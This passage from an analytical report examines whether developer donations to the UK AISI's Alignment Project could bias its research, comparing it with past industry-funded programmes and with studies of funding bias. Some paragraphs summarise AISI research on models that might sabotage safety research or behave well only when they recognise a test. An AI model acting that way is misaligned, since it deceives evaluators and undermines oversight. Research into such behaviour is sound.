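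The projects also depend little on the donors' models so far. The papers on mechanism design and catastrophe are theoretical. Baines and colleagues used Google's Gemma models and the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. Anyone can download these, so no donor could have stopped the work by withdrawing access. The ELLIS Institute's project on test awareness may be more vulnerable to losing access, because it most needs to study the most capable models, and most of those belong to companies that set the terms for outside use.

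None of the ten projects investigates how a donor behaves or sets out to slow or restrict a donor's products, but two could still lead to restrictions. One could show that models behave well only when they recognise a test, which would make the safety results that companies publish before a release less reliable. In the other, Bergemann and Morris aim to give policymakers, as well as developers, tools for governing AI. The same finding could both help and threaten the donors, so the awards do not divide simply into helpful and threatening ones.

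A portfolio unlike the companies' own research would not settle the question either. OpenAI says it gave money to support approaches different from its own, so such a portfolio could be what it wanted to fund.

The bigger problem is that the rejected proposals are secret. Suppose raters who don't know the results sort the 101 shortlisted proposals into those a donor would welcome and those it might not, and 45 of the 60 winners turn out to be welcome. If three-quarters of the shortlist was welcome, a board that ignored donors' interests would have funded about 45 such projects anyway. If only half was, the board would have funded about 30, and chance would rarely push the number below 25 or above 35, so 45 would be strong evidence of bias. Without the rejected proposals, the list of winners can't show which case is true.

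Even this test would miss a modest effect. OpenAI's grant covered about 12 projects. If OpenAI had swayed three of those choices, the number of welcome projects in the second case would rise from 30 to 33, a difference that chance could easily produce. The raters would also need the reviewers' scores, because the welcome proposals might have been better. They could then check whether the welcome proposals won more often than others that the reviewers had rated equally.

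None of this would detect researchers who never applied, or who toned down a proposal because they saw Anthropic's name on the fund. Detecting them would require a second call for proposals on the same topics, from a funder that takes no company money. If the same researchers sent that funder noticeably bolder ideas, the donors' presence probably kept such ideas from reaching the Alignment Project.

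### Testing the models of companies that co-finance the fund

The Alignment Project is a sideline for AISI, which is better known for testing the most capable AI models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Its staff also advise the government on policy towards the same companies. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls being asked, within days of arriving, to check the technical wording of the safety commitments that developers made at the Seoul summit in 2024. If raising money from developers made AISI more lenient with them, its testing and policy advice could suffer as well as the research fund.

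The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests unreleased models because their developers agree to it. The UK government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025, but these are voluntary and not legally binding. AISI also advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits, so access matters for hiring as well as testing.

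In May 2024, before the fund existed, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee expressed concern at reports that some developers had not given the institute access to their models before release. It wanted the government to name any developer that refused access. Its criticism did not concern donations from developers.

Control over access to unreleased models gives the companies much more leverage than their donations do. In 2025 AISI's own funding was about £66 million a year. OpenAI's £5.6 million is less than a tenth of that, and it supports outside researchers, so AISI could lose it without cutting its testing teams. If OpenAI stopped sharing its models before release, AISI could not do a central part of its job. An official worried about losing access would have reason to avoid offending OpenAI even without the grant. The donation might still add to OpenAI's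 leverage, because it gives officials a second relationship to protect and ministers a partnership to announce.

At least one AISI publication since February 2026 does not read as if the institute is protecting its donors. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) describes how AISI tests whether a model would sabotage safety research. The tests place models in simulated scenarios as research assistants inside an AI company. The researchers also checked whether the models could tell these tests from real use, represented by records of AISI's own work with Claude Code, and found that the models did little better than guessing. That is reassuring about the tests, because a model can't easily behave well only during tests if it can't recognise them.

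Souly and colleagues gave reasons to be cautious about the results. Their tests would miss a model that sabotaged research only when it was confident of getting away with it, or only in response to some other trigger. They had tried a limited set of scenarios and had not looked at any danger besides sabotage of safety research. A company could quote the favourable findings in its publicity, but it would have to leave out a good deal to present them as proof that its model was safe.

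AISI also had a security incident in July 2026 involving a model made by Anthropic, one of its donors. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines what the model did, and AISI has published a report on the incident. Both organisations stood to lose from publicity. A tester usually gains credit by exposing a developer's faults, but that incentive is weaker when its own security is also in question. Publishing a report counts in AISI's favour, though someone independent of both would be better placed to judge whether the account is complete.

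Comparing AISI's reports on OpenAI's and Google's models could help separate the effect of the donations from the effect of access, because Google shares models with AISI but does not finance the Alignment Project. Researchers could score the reports, without knowing whose model each one covered, for how prominently AISI stated bad results and how much it conceded to the developer. If only the reports on OpenAI's models softened after February 2026, the grant would be a plausible cause. If the reports on both companies' models softened, dependence on access would be the likelier explanation. The comparison could reveal only a large change in tone, because there are few reports and the models themselves have changed a great deal since February.

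## Earlier public research programmes part-financed by an affected industry

The Alignment Project announced its first awards only in February 2026, so its donors have had little time to react to research that threatens their products. Four older American programmes have longer records. In each, a public body and an industry paid for research that could have hurt the industry. Amazon helped pay for research on unfair AI, the National Football League (NFL) for research on brain injuries, alcohol companies for a trial of moderate drinking, and carmakers for research on exhaust fumes. Amazon's programme is closest to alignment in subject, but the other three give better evidence of what happens when a donor has a lot to lose from the results.

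### Amazon and fairness in AI

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science, joined with Amazon to support research on fairness in AI. Such research might examine why a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with some accents, or whether a hiring tool rejects qualified women. According to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*, each partner would commit up to $10 million over three years. In the first call for proposals, NSF (2019) expected to spend $7.6 million on six to nine projects.

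NSF ran the peer review alone. Amazon could not join or observe the review or see any proposals, so it could not veto a critic or learn what the rejected teams were planning. It received totals, such as the number of proposals in each rating category, and then the winners' names, institutions and budgets so that it could pay them. AISI's rules for the Alignment Project are much looser and let individual funders score applications. Amazon accepted the stricter terms in 2019, so AISI probably could have asked for something similar without losing every corporate donor.

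Amazon had more contact with researchers once NSF had chosen them. Applicants requested a single budget, which NSF and Amazon then divided, signing separate agreements with each winner. A team with a $1 million project might have received $500,000 from each. Amazon could require calls, on-site reviews and reports in its own format. To limit what Amazon could learn, NSF told researchers to share only information they were willing to make public, and withheld its own project reports from the company. Amazon's scientists could advise a project if the researchers wanted them to, but could not direct it.

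Each partner managed its agreements "at its own discretion". This does not make clear whether Amazon could have stopped paying halfway through a project it came to dislike, which would have cost the team in this example half its budget. There is no public sign that Amazon ever did this.

The intellectual property terms suited a company that sells software. Researchers had to release their code under permissive open-source licences, which let anyone build the code into a product and keep the rest of the product secret. NSF and Amazon ruled out licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code, and both had to agree to any exception. Researchers could patent their inventions but had to give NSF and Amazon a free licence that either could pass on. Amazon's rivals could use the code on the same terms but had no automatic right to the patents.

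The publication terms protected researchers well. Grantees had to publish all their results promptly, and could delay releasing data and software only long enough to file a patent. Amazon had no right to approve papers. AISI was much vaguer with its own applicants, whom it told that publication limits would depend on the funder and the project.

Benkler's objection in *Nature* was mainly about who decides what researchers study, so keeping Amazon out of peer review does not address it. Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019) quotes him as arguing that companies "cannot retain the power they have gained to frame research" on the social effects of their systems. He also wanted governments to make companies share enough data to be held accountable.

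The call gives Benkler some support. NSF and Amazon wanted projects that would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". They required computational innovation and expected every project's leader to be an expert in computer science. A sociologist who wanted to ask whether employers should use automated hiring at all would have struggled to meet those terms. But NSF and Amazon also invited proofs that some standards of fairness contradict one another, and methods for detecting bias in systems already in use. Either kind of work could embarrass a company that sells such systems. NSF's computer scientists might well have written much the same call without Amazon, and no earlier draft is public to show what Amazon changed.

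NSF defended the partnership in *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*, arguing that companies could apply results quickly if researchers framed their questions around real data and systems. This is a reasonable argument that the research would be useful, but it does little to address Benkler's worry that the companies would shape it.

The programme made awards for several years. ExecutiveBiz's *NSF Makes 11 Research Project Grants Under Amazon-Backed Fairness in AI Program* counted 11 projects at nine universities in one round, and Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon, announces latest Fairness* reported 13 in a later one. The later round included work on making speech recognition more accessible, which would help both people whom current systems misunderstand and Amazon, which sells a voice assistant. For the last call, NSF (2021) reduced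 project budgets to between $600,000 and $1 million, citing expected demand and available funding.

Nobody outside NSF's partnership with Amazon can tell how the company divided its money, because the award budgets NSF publishes include only its own share, as it explains in its *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*. Amazon could not have used the split to choose winners, since NSF had already picked them. But a team that got 80% of its money from Amazon would have had more reason to please the company than one that got 20%, and readers of its papers could not have known how much came from Amazon.

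The programme is evidence that a public body running an alignment fund can accept a developer's money without letting the developer help decide which research gets funded. It offers much less guidance on limiting a developer's influence over the research agenda. A funder could reduce that influence by publishing its research questions before it looks for company donors.

### The NFL and brain injuries

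The NFL promised $30 million for brain injury research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. The money went through the Foundation for the NIH, a charity that directs private donations to NIH projects and is supposed to keep donors from influencing the research. The league had a strong interest in the results because researchers had linked repeated blows to the head with a degenerative brain disease, and new findings could affect how parents, players and courts viewed the sport.

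The written rules were as clear as Amazon's. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said that the gift was unrestricted and that the research agreement barred the NFL from weighing in on who got the grants. *House report NFL attempted to influence brain injury study*, published on the NFL's website, includes Pallone's account and the league's reply.

NIH decided to fund a large study of football and brain disease led by Robert Stern of Boston University, who had criticised the NFL's handling of concussions. In December 2015, ESPN's *Outside the Lines* reported that the league had balked at paying because of Stern. A league spokesman called the story inaccurate. Four Democrats in Congress then asked whether the league had kept "veto power" over NIH's choices (Office of Rep. Diana DeGette, *Congressional reps*, 2016).

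Democratic committee staff investigated and published a report in May 2016. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Democratic Committee Investigation Finds NFL Improperly Attempted to* gives its main conclusions:

- The league had improperly tried to influence the review of grant applications.
- NIH had nevertheless preserved the integrity of that review.
- The Foundation for the NIH had not done its job as an intermediary.

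The league rejected the allegations. According to ABC7 News, its spokesman said that genuine concerns about the nature of the study and possible conflicts of interest had gone through "the appropriate channels". He also complained that the investigators had accused doctors on the league's Head, Neck and Spine Committee without speaking to them.

The last complaint is fair if true, and staff from only one party wrote the report. But in its defence the league concedes the central fact, that someone on its side objected to a particular study. If Pallone described the agreement correctly, the league should not have done so, even if its concerns were sincere. Walter Koroshetz, who directed the NIH institute concerned and had no obvious partisan motive, told the investigators that he knew of no other case of a private donor trying to intervene in NIH's selection of grants.

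NIH paid for Stern's study with public money, so the league avoided funding the research but failed to stop it. In 2016 Pallone was still urging the league to honour its funding commitments. The partnership ended in 2017 with about half of the $30 million unspent.

A donor who withdraws money can affect which research is funded even when the public body refuses its demands. Suppose an agency has £20 million of its own and a company has promised another £5 million, and the agency's panel ranks 25 projects costing £1 million each. The company objects to the project ranked third, which is led by one of its critics, and withdraws its £5 million. If the agency refuses to drop that project, the five lowest-ranked teams lose their grants instead, and officials will remember this the next time a critic applies.

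The obvious remedy is for the public body to collect the whole gift before anyone chooses projects and to give the donor no right to reclaim it. It isn't public whether OpenAI and Microsoft paid AISI in full at the start or in instalments. The failure of the Foundation for the NIH also illustrates that an organisation between the donor and the researchers protects nobody unless its staff are willing to tell the donor to stop. Its staff had a reason not to, because the foundation exists to raise private money and needs its donors to give again.

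### The trial of moderate drinking

Observational studies have often found that people who drink a little have less heart disease than people who don't drink. But some of the abstainers are former drinkers who may have stopped because they were ill, which makes moderate drinking look healthier than it is. The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial was designed to avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to one drink a day or none. Its researchers planned to enrol 7,800 people.

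The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), expected to contribute $20 million over ten years to the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial, according to DAIC's *NIH Ending Funding for Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (2018). The Foundation for the NIH had raised another $67.7 million in private donations, 77% of the combined total. Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018) names Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard among the donors.

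NIH's rules barred its staff from soliciting gifts and required fair competition for grants. The foundation was supposed to raise the money and keep donors and researchers apart. In this case, the officials and researchers had bypassed that separation before the foundation was involved.

Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge (2020), in *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial*, used emails released by NIH to reconstruct how researchers and officials sought industry funding for the trial. Two established researchers approached Diageo in 2013. Over the next two years, they and officials from NIH's alcohol institute met with companies and trade associations through calls, meals and presentations. The officials acknowledged that the trial was very unlikely to happen without industry money, so they and the researchers had to persuade the companies that the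 trial was in their interest.

The companies asked whether the trial would count breast cancer as an outcome, whether it would exclude women with a family history of the disease, and how the researchers would communicate unfavourable results. One executive suggested narrowing the age range. Years before anyone had enrolled, a researcher reassured the companies that an important finding would be "showing that moderate drinking is safe". The companies also wanted assurance that the public institute would have a central role, because other scientists would then be more likely to accept the findings.

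Officials had meanwhile settled who would run the trial. Other teams could apply, but NIH (2018) found that the trial's eventual leaders had helped to shape the call for proposals while officials were writing it. It also found that nobody had presented the call at an open meeting of the institute's advisory council.

Reporting by *The New York Times* in 2017 and 2018, partly based on freedom of information requests, led NIH's director to order two reviews. NIH never published one of them. The other came from a working group of outside advisers, which reported in June 2018 that:

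- officials' early and frequent contact with the industry called into question the impartiality of the planning
- officials had effectively steered the money to an investigator they had already chosen
- the design might not detect harm, which cast doubt on whether the results would be credible

A trial can be biased without anyone falsifying data. This trial's planned main outcome combined several cardiovascular problems but left out heart failure. Reviewers also thought the trial was too small and too short to show much about cancer. The working group said it "could show benefits while missing harms" (Healio, 2018).

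As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose each group has 3,900 people and 10% of the abstainers, or 390, have a heart attack or stroke during the trial. If a daily drink lowers the risk by a fifth, 312 of the drinkers have one. Chance alone would usually produce a gap of around 25, so a gap of 78 would stand out. Now suppose 1% of the abstainers, or 39 people, develop a particular cancer, and a daily drink raises the risk by a tenth, which means about 43 cases among the drinkers. Chance would easily produce a gap of four, so the researchers could truthfully report a clear benefit for the heart and no significant increase in cancer, even though both effects were real.

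NIH stopped the trial after it had enrolled 105 people and spent $15.8 million, and the underlying question is still unanswered. Mitchell and colleagues note that the researchers still defend the scientific integrity of their decisions. Part of that defence is reasonable, because every trial has to concentrate on some outcomes, a trial about the heart will naturally measure heart disease, and a study large enough to settle the cancer question would have cost far more. But these choices should have come from scientists who did not also need to convince brewers that the trial was a good investment.

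Mitchell and colleagues conclude that officials, researchers and executives produced the trial's biased design together. Researchers made the first approach, and officials broke their own agency's rules. The companies did not need to threaten anyone, because the officials wanted the trial and already knew what might make the companies withdraw.

NIH adopted or proposed several reforms that would also make sense for an alignment fund:

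- NIH, not the donor, makes the final decisions on trial design and data analysis.
- Staff proposing a partnership must describe their earlier contacts with possible donors.
- Scientists outside NIH may attend workshops but should not directly write calls for proposals.
- Officials present ideas for new calls at a public meeting.
- NIH keeps a central record when one of its institutes refuses a partnership, so that a company can't quietly try another institute.

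The trial's public record was also misleading. NIH acknowledged that the US registry of clinical trials listed only the alcohol institute as sponsor, although the foundation's website named the five companies. A doctor who looked up the trial there would have thought it was an ordinary government study.

AISI's fundraising looks better than this, because Irving's appeal was public and came after the agenda and the shortlist existed. But it has the same weakness, because people who ran the research programme also asked for the money. Nobody has published what they discussed with OpenAI or Microsoft before those companies agreed to give.

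### The Health Effects Institute

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on air pollution, and in the 1970s it often disagreed with the car industry about the science. The head of the agency and the industry's chief executives discussed a better arrangement in 1978 and 1979 and launched the Health Effects Institute in 1980. The institute is a non-profit that funds and reviews research on how vehicle emissions and other air pollution affect health. The agency and the worldwide motor industry typically each pay about half of its core budget.

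Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) describes how it keeps its sponsors away from the research:

- **Board:** The sponsors approve the directors, who cannot be affiliated with any of them.
- **Research committee:** The board appoints independent scientists who set the final priorities and choose which studies to recommend. Sponsors can suggest topics.
- **Review committee:** A separate group of scientists evaluates each finished study and writes a commentary that the institute publishes with it.
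- **Publication:** The institute publishes all results, along with the underlying data where confidentiality allows.
- **Policy:** The institute neither takes nor recommends positions on policy.

Scientists who chose a study and supervised it for several years will want it to succeed and may overlook its faults, whether or not companies helped pay for it. Having a separate committee review the study addresses this problem, because its members had no part in choosing it. The institute also hires outside auditors to check studies that are likely to influence regulation.

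The sponsors' right to approve directors is less worrying because the carmakers and the regulator share it. Neither can fill the board with sympathisers unless the other agrees, so a board that leans heavily towards one of them is unlikely. The danger is that both may prefer cautious directors. Health Effects Institute reports that the board then appoints the committees without asking the sponsors.

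Having many corporate sponsors also reduces dependence on any one of them. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review for Congress by the US government's audit office, lists 24 manufacturers among the sponsors. If they divided the industry's half equally, each paid about 2% of the budget. A single dissatisfied carmaker could have left without doing much damage, whereas the Alignment Project would lose about a fifth of its money without OpenAI.

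The Health Effects Institute's best-known test concerned the Six Cities study. Harvard researchers had followed about 8,000 adults in six US cities, and reported in 1993 that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other differences. The EPA relied partly on this study when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and their allies in Congress attacked the study and demanded the data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Harvard asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis.

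A team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa checked the data against the original records, repeated the calculations and then tried many other statistical models. In 2000 it reported a difference of 28%, almost the same as the original figure. The team also found some complications, including a stronger association among people with less education, but the main result held up. This went against the interests of industries that hoped to weaken the new limits, including the one that paid half of the institute's core budget.

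A published result that a sponsor disliked is better evidence of independence than rules are, but this is only one result, and the circumstances favoured publication. The original study was already famous, so people would have noticed if the institute had withheld the reanalysis. A harder test would be a study unknown outside the institute that found a new danger in a sponsor's product. The institute's practice of publishing everything should cover such a study, but its own account of that practice is weaker evidence than an outside comparison of funded studies with published reports.

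The institute would also be harder to copy than its list of rules suggests. The EPA regulates the motor industry and has often wanted evidence of harm that carmakers would prefer not to see, so splitting the institute's funding equally between them balances opposed interests. Splitting the Alignment Project's budget equally between the British government and the developers would not produce the same balance, because both want people to adopt AI. A closer match would be a fund that developers shared with a regulator able to block their products, or with philanthropies willing to offend them.

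### How the four cases compare

| | NSF and Amazon | NFL gift | Drinking trial | Health Effects Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company money | Up to $10 million | $30 million promised | $67.7 million in private donations, mostly from alcohol companies | About half of core funding |
| Who sought the money | Not clear | Not clear | Researchers, then NIH officials | The regulator and the industry together |
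| Could the donor withhold it? | Possibly, under its separate agreements | Yes, in practice | Yes, until it had agreed to the plan | Mainly when funding comes up for renewal, every five years |
| Was the government's share fixed? | Matched overall, but not published for each project | No, NIH paid for the disputed study | $20 million planned, far too little to run the trial | Typically about half |
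| Who controlled selection | NSF | NIH, despite the league's objections | Officials who had already chosen the investigator | An independent committee |
| Result | Awards made, agenda disputed | Study went ahead without the league's money | NIH stopped the trial | Published findings unwelcome to industry |

The power to withhold money matters most when the public body has something to lose. The football league used it after NIH had chosen a grantee, when its objection was easy to recognise and NIH could resist. The alcohol companies had this power while officials were still planning the trial. Their influence was harder to see and did more damage because nobody had to overrule a panel or break a contract. Rules that cover only selection would have applied to the league's objection but not to the companies' influence on planning.

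The Health Effects Institute reduces this power by asking for renewals every five years and by spreading the cost over many companies. A sponsor can still leave, but it has to object to the institute's whole programme, not just one study. Amazon's case falls in between, because it could not object to a project before selection but had its own agreement with every winner afterwards.

It also matters who asks for the money. An official who has spent two years persuading companies to pay for a project is badly placed to supervise it, because admitting a flaw could mean losing the project. It is probably safest for someone with no role in the research to raise the money, on terms the public body has already published. The football case shows that separate fundraisers can also be too anxious to please donors. Their jobs need to be secure even if they lose a gift, which is hard to arrange at a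 charity that exists to attract gifts.

A fixed government share helps only if it is large enough to keep the research going without the company. The alcohol institute planned to contribute $20 million, but its trial would have cost several times that. NIH could ignore the NFL because it had other money for Stern's study. For the same reason, AISI's own contribution to the Alignment Project, which it has not published, matters more than the total. If AISI could have paid for the best 30 projects alone, a donor's threat to leave would have endangered the other 30, but a donor would have had much more power over the whole list if AISI could have paid for only five.

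The two partners' interests seem to matter at least as much as their shares of the funding. In the drinking trial, officials and companies both wanted the project to go ahead and expected it to find a benefit, so having a public partner added little protection. In the pollution research, each side had a reason to watch the other for bias. Alignment funds fall between these cases because a government that wants AI adopted still has to deal with the harm if a dangerous system is released, and its own safety researchers have professional reasons to find problems.

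### How much four cases can prove

These cases are not a random sample. The football gift and the drinking trial are well known because they went wrong, and the Health Effects Institute is well known because people regard it as a model. Programmes in which a company paid, a panel chose the projects and researchers published without incident are much less likely to attract a congressional report. *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?*, a history of the alcohol trial, mentions a $230 million, five-year partnership that the Foundation for the NIH announced in 2014, with half the money coming from drug companies. Half of the cases in this comparison involve a serious breach, but if the foundation had managed 100 partnerships and only the two described here had failed, its failure rate would be 2%.

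Other failures may remain undiscovered. The problems with the Boston University grant became public because people talked to reporters, and the alcohol emails partly because reporters used freedom of information law. A company that chose its words more carefully, or officials who phoned instead of writing, might have left no evidence. The known cases therefore don't support even a rough estimate of how often company money distorts a public programme.

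After the drinking trial, NIH told the directors of its institutes to examine all their partnerships with companies and non-profits over the previous 24 months, including how staff had dealt with each partner before choosing it. Publishing the number of partnerships reviewed, and the number with similar problems, would allow a better estimate of how common such problems are. The estimate would still miss influence that left no record, but it would be far more informative than another well-known scandal.

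The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. The Health Effects Institute has balanced public and industry funding, an independent board, two committees, many corporate sponsors and a regulator as its public partner. Any one of these might explain its record, or the record may depend on all of them. A fund that copied only the two committees could fail because it lacked a strong public partner. All four programmes are American, and only Amazon's concerned AI.

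The cases can rule out some sweeping claims. The NFL's behaviour refutes the idea that a donor will stay out of selection because an agreement requires it, and the Six Cities reanalysis refutes the idea that an organisation with industry money can never publish results the industry dislikes. The drinking trial shows that a public body can introduce the bias itself, so a government partner is not sufficient protection. The cases cannot show how likely the same things are to happen in an alignment fund. To estimate that, researchers have to compare large numbers of studies with different funding sources.

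## What comparisons of study results say about mixed funding

Most comparisons of study results by funding source come from medicine. Researchers collect studies of similar questions, sort them by who paid, and check how often the conclusions in each group favored the funder. The groups are usually studies with only company money, studies with only non-profit or public money, and studies with mixed funding from both. The mixed group matters most here because work supported by a jointly financed fund would usually belong to it, but researchers often leave it out.

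*Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) excluded articles with mixed funding from its analysis of research on soft drinks, juice and milk. Two of the researchers rated the conclusions of 206 articles as favourable, neutral or unfavourable to the drink, without knowing who had written or paid for each article. A third classified the funders without seeing the conclusions. The odds of a favourable conclusion rather than an unfavourable one were 7.6 times as high with only industry money as with none, although the sample was so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 46. Nearly a third of the articles that named a funder had mixed funding, and the researchers excluded these because industry's share varied too much among them.

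The study also counted an article as mixed if its funding came from a public body that promotes the product, such as the US Department of Agriculture. By that rule, a fund could count as mixed if a government department that wants faster AI adoption contributed to it, even if no company did.

### The odds in 370 drug trials

*Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (Als-Nielsen and colleagues, 2003) counted trials with mixed funding as a separate group. It examined 370 randomised trials from 25 reviews by Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence, and recorded whether each trial's authors recommended the experimental drug as the treatment of choice. They did so in 16% of trials with non-profit funding, 30% of those that named no funder, 35% of those with mixed funding and 51% of those with company funding.

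Als-Nielsen and colleagues checked whether companies were simply testing better drugs. The odds of a recommendation were still 5.3 times as high in company-funded trials as in non-profit ones (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 14.4) after they adjusted for how well the drug worked, how many adverse events it caused, and the trial's quality, size, publication year, place of publication and choice of control treatment. The researchers suggested that authors with company funding may have interpreted their results too generously.

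The odds are the number of trials that recommended the drug divided by the number that did not. For every 100 trials of each type, the published percentages give:

| Funding | Recommended the drug | Did not | Odds | Compared with non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit | 16 | 84 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Mixed | 35 | 65 | 0.54 | 2.8 |
| Company | 51 | 49 | 1.04 | 5.5 |

Before adjustment, the odds for mixed trials were therefore 2.8 times those for non-profit trials and about half those for company trials. Adjustment barely changed the ratio for company trials, from 5.5 to 5.3, so it might not have changed the mixed ratio much either. But mixed trials could have tested different sorts of drugs, and we can't tell from the adjusted company ratio whether they did.

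### Where mixed funding falls in other studies

If adding public money always halved the bias, mixed funding should fall about midway between the other two groups in other studies too. Some studies do show this pattern. PharmaTimes' *Drugmaker-backed trials ‘favour newer therapies’* reported it in 324 trials of heart treatments from three leading journals. But only 66 of those trials were jointly funded, according to MDedge, so the eight-point gap between them and the non-profit trials could easily be due to chance.

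In other studies, research with mixed funding had results much like those of company-funded research. *Outcome reporting among drug trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov* (2010) covered 546 trials of five types of drug and any published results. Of the published trials funded mainly by a non-profit with a company contribution, 85% had positive results, the same proportion as for those funded mainly by industry.

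*Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects* (Huss, Egger and colleagues, 2006) compared 59 laboratory studies of mobile phone radiation, a field where finding no effect suits industry. Studies with mixed funding found an effect almost as often as publicly funded ones, and they had the best methods of any group. But there were only 14 mixed studies and 11 public ones, so there could still be a large difference in either direction. Huss and colleagues also pointed out that public or charitable funders might favour researchers who expect to find harm, so studies without company funding aren't necessarily unbiased.

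*The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) is the largest of these studies to separate mixed funding. It covers 509 trials published between 2013 and 2015, of which 117 had mixed funding. The study measured how much better patients did on the new treatment than on the old one or a placebo, rather than rating the trials' conclusions. It reports this as an odds ratio, where 1.34 means that the odds of a good outcome were about a third higher with the new treatment. Trials with mixed funding and trials with non-profit funding had almost identical ratios, and company-funded trials had a much higher one.

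*Are potentially clinically meaningful benefits misinterpreted in cardiovascular randomized trials?* found no clear difference by funding source in 92 heart trials without a statistically significant result. Such results leave authors plenty of room for a flattering interpretation. Authors with mixed funding called the treatment superior slightly more often than those with only industry funding, but the numbers are tiny.

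| Studies compared | Outcome that suits the company | Non-profit or public | Mixed | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 drug trials | Authors recommend the drug | 16% | 35% | 51% |
| 324 heart trials | New treatment does better | 49% | 57% | 68% |
| Registered drug trials | Positive published result | 61% (non-profit only) | 85% | 85% |
| Mobile phone studies | No significant effect | 18% | 29% | 67% |
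| 509 trials in leading journals | Higher odds ratio for patients | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.92 |
| 92 heart trials without a significant result | Authors call the treatment superior | 15% | 23% | 19% |

Mixed funding has no consistent position in this table, probably because the category covers very different arrangements, from a company that designed a trial and let a charity pay for part of it to a company that only supplied free pills. The second arrangement resembles a gift of computing credits. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado counted free drugs as company funding. When they left out the 22 mixed drug trials that had received free drugs, the ratio for mixed trials fell only from 1.63 to 1.62. This is slight evidence that in-kind gifts are about as risky as cash.

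### What the larger reviews add

The best-known summary of the evidence on company funding is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017. They combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. They rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

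Sponsored studies were as good as the others on most standard checks of method, and better at keeping patients and researchers from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. A panel that checks only whether a study is technically sound could therefore miss the bias. The review counts a study as sponsored even if a company paid for only part of it, so its ratios can't show whether having a public partner helps.

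Sponsors can also influence which studies exist. In the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero, who also worked on the Cochrane review, described a separate review of sponsors' effects on research agendas. That review, which Bero, Fabbri and their colleagues published in 2018, included 36 studies from several fields. In the 19 that compared topics by sponsor, industry tended to favour products and activities it could sell. Seven used internal company documents, which showed companies trying to reshape whole fields to support their legal and policy positions. In the other ten, researchers answered questions about their own experience and were generally aware that sponsors could affect their priorities.

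This evidence on agendas may be more useful for alignment than the evidence on conclusions, because a company can affect the choice of topic even when the research does not test a product. But it does not show how often joint funds have the same effect, because the review excluded papers that did not report industry sponsorship separately from other funding.

### Company money in AI research

Nobody appears to have done a comparable study of conclusions in AI research. The best recent work measures how common company ties are and how those ties relate to papers' topics and citations.

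Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used acknowledgements to identify the funders of about 49,800 papers, mainly from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the conference papers. Of the industry-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Papers with public or non-profit funding drew more on theoretical work, so the Alignment Project's emphasis on theory looks more typical of public funding than of company funding. Gnewuch and Ruas had no separate category for papers with both public and private funding, and said that how the two interact still needed study.

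In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) looked at authors' employers instead. Of 58,687 papers on language processing, 28% had at least one author from a company and fewer than 3% had only company authors, so about a quarter combined company and academic authors. Those papers are the closest to a mixed group in these studies, but sharing an author with a company differs from taking its grant, and Bosten and Kleinberg did not compare the papers' conclusions.

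The clearest evidence on how funding relates to the topics researchers study comes from a neighbouring field. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, using public records to identify authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. About 49% of the articles had such a tie, but only 20% disclosed one. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. The pattern fits a preference for blaming users over products, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether company money had changed researchers' interests or companies had chosen researchers who already had them.

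None of the three isolates jointly financed work, so there is no figure for AI research comparable to the 2.8 for mixed drug trials.

### How far the medical evidence applies to alignment

Unlike a drug trial, much alignment theory has no product and no result that a product's maker wants. If an economist proves that a test can't reveal a model's hidden abilities, money from Anthropic doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. A donor could influence which theorem the economist tries to prove, or how optimistically the introduction describes it, but the medical ratios don't measure either effect. Applying the 2.8 to the whole Alignment Project would therefore be a mistake.

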